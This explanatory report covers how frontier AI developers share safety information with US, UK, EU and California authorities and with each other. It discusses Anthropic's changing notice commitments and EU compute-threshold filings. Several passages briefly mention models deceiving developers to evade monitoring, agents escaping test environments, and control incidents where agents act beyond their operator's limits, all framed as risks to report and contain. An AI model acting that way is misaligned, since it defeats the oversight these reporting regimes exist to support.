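# How frontier AI developers share information with governments, AI safety institutes and each other

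## Who shares information with whom, and how the arrangements began

A company testing an unreleased model may find that the model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and so needs stronger protections than the company's earlier models had. The company must then decide whom to tell.

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how a model performed in tests of dangerous capabilities or which techniques defeat its safeguards. Since 2023 they have shared some of this knowledge with governments, state-run testing institutes and one another. Most of this sharing is voluntary. The European Union and several US states now require some of it by law, but no US federal AI statute does.

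### The recipients and their powers

An American developer's usual federal contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 its official name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though it had signed its agreements with developers as CAISI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. The center runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

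CAISI cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone, so it sees only what developers agree to show it. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed theirs, and Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their 2024 agreements.

A company that sends CAISI sensitive information also has reason to ask who will read it. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A month later two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The AP story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center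 for AI safety* (2026), also reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

CAISI's UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it tests models before and after release and does its own safety research. It also depends on developers' consent, because no statute lets it require access or block a launch. It has more money than CAISI and a more stable position within government, which may matter more to developers than the formal powers both bodies lack.

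The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, can legally compel developers to share information. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10^25. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office can ask for documents and evaluate the model itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

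California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes, also receives reports from frontier AI developers. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 and in force since January 2026, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office. Large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state's Attorney General enforces these requirements and can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

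Competing developers share information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which calls itself an industry-supported non-profit in *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*. Its members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities under a voluntary agreement of March 2025, and the FMF has no authority over them beyond what they signed. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the FMF stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not on the list of members, so it does not receive warnings through the FMF.

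A developer that finds an unreleased model has become dangerous can still largely choose whether to tell a government promptly, even though this is arguably the most useful information it could share. CAISI, UK AISI and the FMF would all like to receive such findings, but none can require them. The EU and California have legal reporting requirements, but these mostly depend on other facts. In the EU, the first notice depends on the amount of training compute, regardless of test results. In California, a developer must report when an incident occurs or when its next summary of internal risks is due.

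### Sharing, reporting and response

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the three activities in the title by their timing, direction, purpose and participants. People in the field often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably, and sometimes "incident response" as well.

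Developers, researchers and governments exchange information continuously to learn together and prevent problems. For example, a developer might brief an agency on early results from red-teaming (attacking its own model to find weak points). No event requires these briefings, and the developer can stop giving them.

Incident reporting starts with an event that meets a written definition, and the company must usually notify an authority within a set time. Information goes only from the company to the authority, so that the authority knows what is happening in the industry it oversees. Under SB 53, for example, a model causes a critical safety incident if it deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services even if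 nobody was hurt.

Incident response means containing a problem and recovering from it in real time. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff do most of this work. Outsiders such as forensic consultants or a government agency may join in, and which way information flows depends on the case. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on incident response in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a developer whose AI agent misbehaves in training, for example, should shut it down, preserve the model's weights and the environment as far as an investigation needs them, and check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting.

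One event can call for containment, a legal notice and a warning to other developers. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, for example, the developer's engineers contain it first. The lawyers work out whether the event meets a legal definition and, if so, file a notice. The security team may then tell other developers how the agent escaped, since their systems could have the same security flaw.

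The distinction matters for near-misses. An agent's failed escape attempt, for example, may not meet any statutory definition but still be worth knowing about. The FMF would leave such cases to voluntary sharing. It argues that if the law required companies to report every anomaly, authorities would receive too many reports to handle and companies would become wary of mentioning early signs at all. It also warns against making disclosure in a sharing forum trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

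The FMF's members fund it, and they are the companies that would have to file the reports. Some of its advice is convenient for them, notably that those obliged to report should help write the definitions and that deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis. The worry about deadlines is reasonable where an authority wants a root cause, because a company that must name one within days will guess. It is weaker where the first notice need only give the facts known so far, with the analysis to follow. The argument about near-misses also has a gap, because voluntary channels catch them only if companies use them, and a company may be least willing to report its most embarrassing ones.

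The FMF also argues that requiring companies to report does not give governments the capacity to act on the reports. A recipient needs named staff and a procedure before the first notice arrives. CAISI's budget and vacant leadership cast doubt on whether it is prepared.

Official usage follows the FMF's scheme only loosely. The October guidance concerns what the agencies call a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The guidance's last stage, "reporting", covers both notices that the law already requires, including those to CISA, and voluntary sharing of control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. A near-miss that the FMF would file under sharing therefore falls under reporting in the guidance. For anyone acting on these documents, the heading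 matters less than whether a law requires the notice, because that determines whether there is a deadline and a penalty.

### How the arrangements began

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September. The companies promised to test their models before release, protect the weights, and share information with governments and across the industry about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing this information. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulation has yet done so. The commitments had no deadlines or penalties. Neither the American nor the British testing institute existed yet,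 so the commitments could hardly have named one as the recipient.

Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its mandate at launch, according to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, was to establish trusted and secure mechanisms for sharing safety information among companies, governments and others. The members took twenty months to sign an agreement among themselves, which the FMF attributes partly to its work with company experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover. The FMF has not yet extended this sharing to governments. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026 it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in its May brief it spoke only of exploring what it might appropriately share with governments.

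President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The US AI Safety Institute, which Axios traces to the same order, continued to operate after the order was revoked.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Several governments and leading developers agreed there that states should have a role in testing the most capable models before and after release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week, which gave developers government bodies to send their models to. The two institutes later ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation, which NIST still lists in its news under their old names.

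At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company was not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still to share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each company.

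The signatories included Zhipu AI of China, now called Z.ai. The company's GLM-5.2 was open-weight when CAISI assessed it in 2026, so anyone could download and test it without the developer's help. Governments can learn a good deal about such a model without a sharing arrangement, but only after its release.

Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI that June. In its announcement, which ASME quotes in *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Axios found that CAISI continued to evaluate models after the change, and it signed up more developers in 2026. The latest name change followed an executive order directing agencies to write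 "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which ExecutiveGov mentions in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The federal government has since sought early access to developers' models without requiring it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, directed agencies to design a process for developers to give them access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, a separate clause rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

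The main channels that have grown out of all this are as follows.

| Sender | Recipient | Trigger | Voluntary or binding | Began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with an agreement | CAISI | Testing before or after a release | Voluntary | 2024 |
| Developer | US agencies, under the June 2026 order | A "covered frontier model" nearing release | Voluntary | 2026 |
| Developer | CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Control incident or near-miss in training or evaluation | Voluntary | 2026 |
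| Developer | UK AISI | Testing before or after a release | Voluntary | 2023 |
| Signatory of the Seoul commitments | Home government or other trusted actor | Safety detail too sensitive to publish | Voluntary | 2024 |
| Developer with a model on the EU market, or bound for it | European Commission (AI Office) | Training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, or is sure to | Binding | 2025 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Binding | 2025 |
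| Developer covered by SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident; for large developers, also periodic risk summaries | Binding | 2026 |
| FMF member | Other FMF members | Vulnerability, threat or capability of concern | Voluntary | 2025 |

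## Deciding that a model's capabilities call for telling the government

No US federal law requires a developer to report an alarming test result, so whether officials hear of one promptly depends largely on what the company has promised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in effect from May 14, 2025 to February 24, 2026, required the company to notify the US government once a model needed more than baseline protections. Anthropic has since dropped that promise.

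### How version 2.2 led from a test to a notice

Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2, the baseline, included training models to refuse harmful requests and securing them against most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 added defences against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of the model's weights by mostly non-state attackers, such as criminal gangs and terrorists.

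Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for a model once it reached certain capability thresholds. A model reached one of these, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic measured that help against what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. A model reached another threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to apply ASL-3 security and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

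Testing began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had examined thoroughly. A model qualified if its automated test results had improved as much as they would have with four times the training compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model had accumulated. Other models needed no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, ordered full testing.

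In the full assessment, Anthropic's staff had the burden of showing that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. They mapped how someone might misuse the model and tested it for the skills involved. They ran these tests on versions without safety training, because a thief or a skilled jailbreaker would not face refusals. They also informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and make a decision within about a month of the model qualifying for the assessment.

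Staff then wrote a Capability Report, which set out the findings, argued that the model was far enough from each threshold and recommended whether to deploy it. The chief executive and the RSO made the decision. Before deploying the model, they had to share their decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy.

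If staff could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. The company would apply the ASL-3 safeguards that the threshold required, document them in a Safeguards Report and test the model again to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. If the safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the RSO could approve a stopgap, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. Failing that, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete the weights.

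The promise to tell the government appears in section 7.2, separate from this procedure, in a list of transparency commitments. Anthropic "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" when any model "requires stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard". The one-sentence clause includes no deadline, no named agency and no description of what the notice should contain.

Read together with the procedure, the clause applies once Anthropic concludes it cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold. A worrying test result does not trigger it, and weeks could pass between the result and the conclusion.

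### What the clause left open

Anthropic did not define which entities were "relevant". In May 2025 the obvious candidate was the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI a month later, but a finding about nuclear weapons might equally have gone to a national security agency. On a literal reading, Anthropic could also have met the commitment by notifying an office where nobody could act on the notice. A footnote left unintended ambiguities to the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive, so the people responsible for giving the notice could also decide who should get it. The clause did not cover other governments. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic planned to share its confidential list of worrying weapons-related capabilities with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, but such a list does not show which models have those capabilities.

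Anthropic seems to have owed a notice even when it upgraded a model's safeguards as a precaution, though this case is less clear. The policy's glossary describes ASL-3 as "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", which covers precautionary upgrades too. Anthropic expected long periods in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk, and would therefore "choose to implement" the stronger safeguards. One could argue that a model does not *require* ASL-3 if Anthropic merely chose it, so no notice was due, but this seems a weaker reading given the glossary's definition.

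If precautionary upgrades did not count, the clause would have covered very little, because in practice Anthropic applied safeguards as a precaution. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that some models had clearly approached the thresholds, but it remained substantially unsure whether they had passed them. It had applied the relevant safeguards anyway.

Even on the generous reading, the clause did not cover some cases. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security nearly in place by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but this was preparation and required no notice. Anthropic also set no threshold for hacking. It listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating and did not specify required safeguards. A model could therefore have become exceptionally good at hacking without triggering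 a notice, as long as its other abilities stayed below the thresholds.

The clause set no deadline, so Anthropic could have notified an agency before a launch, on launch day or months later and still kept its word. A late notice is of little use to an agency that wanted to test the model before release. The clause also set no minimum content, so a one-line email would have been enough. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected that it would "likely" share evaluation details with a US government entity if it kept a model for further training or limited use instead of releasing it publicly, but it firmly promised only the notice.

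Another footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. An Anthropic model might then have crossed the threshold without "requiring" more than ASL-2, so the notice clause might no longer have applied. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards this way, it would invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government, so officials would still have heard from it.

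### What replaced the clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole scheme on February 24, 2026. The notice clause does not appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. That version's governance section covers Anthropic's duties to its board, the Trust and its staff, and a roughly annual outside review of procedure, but it contains no duty to notify a government agency. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 do not mention deleting the clause, so Anthropic almost certainly removed it in the February rewrite. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found on November 12 that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August risk report, which suggests that version 3.4 was still in force.

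Anthropic did not explain the omission in its announcement or in the changelog. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a detailed comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, does not discuss it either. Part of the reason may be that the old clause compared what a model required with ASL-2, and Anthropic now uses the levels only as labels for protections it already has in place. That would explain why Anthropic had to remove the old clause, though it could have written a new one.

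In Version 3.4, Anthropic explicitly promises to inform policymakers at only one threshold, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, write policy recommendations for early detection and response, and "share this content with policymakers". Version 3.4 does not define "policymakers", so the term could mean members of Congress, Commerce Department officials or a foreign health ministry. The information could be useful for biodefence, but Anthropic could keep this promise without telling policymakers which model had crossed the threshold, and there is again no deadline.

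Anthropic has also changed the threshold, and therefore when it will tell policymakers about a model. In version 3.0, the threshold applied to a model that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make a weapon capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May 2026 version requires a more capable model, one that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose expertise such a project would otherwise need, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could take a weapon from design to use. It also lowers the bar for potential damage, which need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change.

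Most other information is now published, so officials see it at the same time as the public. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, with some redactions, every three to six months. Between reports, it will publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

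The 30-day promise covers risks from misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and from automated AI research, but not from weapons. Suppose testers find that an internal model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to notify the US government. Under version 3.4, the 30-day deadline does not apply, and the promise to policymakers does not apply either because the weapon is not novel. Anthropic must publish an analysis only if it releases the model to the public. In the meantime, it could still tell CAISI voluntarily, and California's emergency office might learn of the risk from one of the periodic summaries that state law requires. Anthropic sets out its plans for meeting such legal requirements in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

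The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that the company would "aim to" share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reached one of the framework's critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This trigger is narrower than Anthropic's old one, since a developer that believes its safeguards are adequate need not tell anyone. The framework was more specific about what the company would share, which might include evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 said that the company would immediately notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event. A dangerous test result alone would not trigger that commitment. Both texts are more than a year old and may have been superseded.

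| Text | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, notice clause | Model requires more than ASL-2 | A "relevant" US government entity | None | Not specified | "will" |
| Anthropic 2.2, footnote | Model not publicly deployed | A relevant US government entity | None | Evaluation details | "currently expect", "likely" |
| Anthropic 3.4, novel weapons | Model can replace scarce weapons expertise | "Policymakers" | None | Threat pathways and policy recommendations | "will" |
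| Anthropic 3.4, released model | Public release of a significantly more capable model | The public | On release | Risk analysis | "will" |
| Anthropic 3.4, internal model | Significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research | The public | 30 days from the determination | Risk analysis | "will" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Critical capability level with unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Appropriate government authorities | None | May include model information, evaluation results and mitigation plans | "aim to" |
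| xAI, August 2025 | Imminent threat of a significantly harmful event | Law enforcement | Immediately | Not specified | "would" |

### How much flexibility is justified

There is a reasonable case for loose wording because a deadline needs a starting date, and capability tests often don't provide one. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

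Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been just as hard to apply. A model, or the company's work as a whole, reaches it if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In August, according to Zinner, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. If a notice had been due within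 days of crossing the threshold, even people with extensive access to the data could not have agreed on whether the notice period had begun.

Anthropic has also kept changing its definition of the threshold. In February it asked whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April it clarified that "progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, since some readers had thought it meant researchers' productivity. In July it ruled out cases where AI tools helped greatly but overall progress was steady or slowing. In the changelog to version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

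There are also practical arguments against making policies too specific. A policy that named the US AI Safety Institute in May 2025 would have been out of date a month later. Rigid timetables can also lead to worse tests. Anthropic admitted on its policy page in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It decided it needed more flexibility and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

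A company knows when it made a decision, even though tests may never establish when its model became dangerous. Anthropic, for example, knows the day it decided to apply ASL-3. A clause in its policy could give it five working days from that decision to tell CAISI which threshold it cannot rule out and which safeguards it is applying. The company could state its uncertainty in the notice. The policy could also name a default recipient and its successors, and leave the company free to add others.

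Williams and Freund write that under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a good argument against attaching burdensome consequences to a threshold. It is a weaker argument against attaching a notice, which takes almost no effort to send, although a company may worry about leaks or about what the agency will do next.

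The main problem with loose wording is that outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept its promise. If nobody knows who should have received a notice or by when, outsiders cannot distinguish a notice that was never sent from one sent in private. Williams and Freund complain that under version 3.0 Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". The complaint applies at least as well to the old clause, because a private notice need not leave a public trace.

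More precise wording would not have stopped Anthropic from deleting the clause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company has always been able to revise its policy. A legal duty would be harder to drop. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), now proposes laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Such an evaluator might see a threshold decision as it happened, but the government would benefit only if the evaluator were free to report it.

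### What governments heard about Opus 4, Mythos Preview and Astra

On May 22, 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. On the better reading of the clause, it therefore owed a US government entity a notice. The company announced the upgrade publicly on the day of the release. When it looked back on the episode in February 2026, it mentioned the new safeguards but not whether it had sent a notice. Some officials probably knew in advance, even if Anthropic sent no formal notice, because the company wrote in September 2025 that the American and British institutes had tested prototypes of its safeguards before deployment.

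Anthropic had removed the notice clause from its policy by the time it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The main concern was hacking, and the company released the model only to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its announcement said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive cyber capabilities with US government officials. This is a clearer public statement than the one on Opus 4, although it does not establish when the discussions began. Anthropic's policy did not require these discussions. Version 2.2, which had no cyber threshold, would have required a notice only because the model also needed ASL-3 protections for another reason, such as its knowledge of biology.

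OpenAI disclosed its concerns about GPT-6 Astra publicly before it had resolved them. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the highest cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) covers the restrictions that followed. OpenAI recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it named Astra its first Critical model on September 1. The release to a limited set of organisations began two days later, so officials could have learned of the concerns from the news almost four weeks before it.

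The public dates do not show when OpenAI first told an agency. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra, so at least one government body had seen the model before its release. As of September, the White House had still not published its framework for voluntary early access, so it is hard for an outsider to judge what notice OpenAI should have given.

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that it had reached its automated-research threshold. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to warn investors of serious risks. Zinner, whose newsletter lists a bot as co-author, compared successive versions of the prospectus. On November 2 Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on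 its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, relaying a report by Gizmodo, describes the same change. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

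Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may have told CAISI privately. If it did not, CAISI would have had to learn of the determination from a document written for investors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who promised on November 5 that a public report on where the company stands against its policy would follow in the coming weeks. The policy's own 30-day deadline probably does not apply, because it starts when Anthropic makes a determination about a model it already uses internally, and the company based this determination on models it expects to build.

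## Filing the notices that the law requires before anything goes wrong

Laws in the European Union and several US states require frontier developers to file or publish documents even if their models have never harmed anyone. Unlike the promise that Anthropic deleted, these duties apply whatever a company's own policies say. Most take effect once a company has used a certain amount of computation to train a model, and some of the American ones also depend on the company's revenue.

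### Calculating a model's training compute

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is ten times higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rule of thumb for estimating where a planned model will fall:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

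Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both.

The rule works for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models are instead "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the rule to all 671 billion parameters gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold. Applying it to the 37 billion used per token, which reflects the computation the chips actually did, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,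 a third of the threshold.

A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's examples assume that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 56 days to train the 200-billion-parameter model.

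The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore be slightly over the threshold. California's law has no such margin, so a developer whose rough estimate is 1.2 × 10^26 should calculate more carefully or assume that the law covers it.

The two laws also differ in which compute counts toward the threshold. The Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score answers during training. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but its definition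 does not mention compute used to generate data. A developer near either threshold should keep a separate total for each law.

### The notice to the European Commission

A developer must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the EU threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, keeps this deadline.

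The notice is often due before the model exists. Companies reserve chips well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If the estimate is lower, they must keep counting. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after that run starts, including changes after release, as work on the same model. A model that launches at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later through additional reinforcement learning.

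In the notice, the developer gives its estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate. The notice need not include test results. The developer sends it through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also require for frameworks, model reports and incident reports.

A developer that wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size must provide more information than one that accepts the classification. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture and training techniques.

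The best argument for an exemption is that the model is not among the most advanced, a standard that rises as other models improve. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model might have a chance. It will not exempt a model on the grounds that safeguards make it safe enough. The developer has to comply with the rules for systemic-risk models while it waits for an answer.

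A company that modifies another developer's model may also have to notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes responsible as a provider if its modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the company. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection.

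The law has a large gap because these duties apply only to companies that place a model on the EU market. A company that trains a very large model in California and uses it only for its own research may have none of these duties. The Commission does count internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. That would cover an unreleased model that runs part of a service sold in the EU, but perhaps not one that only helps design its successor.

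### Safety frameworks and model reports

The notice also sets a deadline for companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary text that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages risk across all its models, and a Model Report, which applies that process to one model.

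In the Framework, a company defines risk tiers and describes the safeguards each would need. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. That forecast may be more useful to the AI Office than the compute figure, since it gives officials time to prepare. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think it is no longer adequate.

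The Model Report describes the risks the company identified, its analysis of them and its safeguards. As the law firm BCLP notes, signatories must provide it before placing the model on the market. Measure 7.7 of the Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim report and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith.

Suppose a company decides on March 1, 2027 to train the 200-billion-parameter model and launches it in the EU on September 1. Its notice is due by March 15. If it files that day, it must confirm its Framework by April 12 and give the AI Office access to it by April 19. The Model Report is due by the launch, or by September 22 with the full extension. The AI Office would know about the model more than five months before the launch, but it might not receive the company's risk analysis until then. It would have to request any test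 results it wanted to see earlier.

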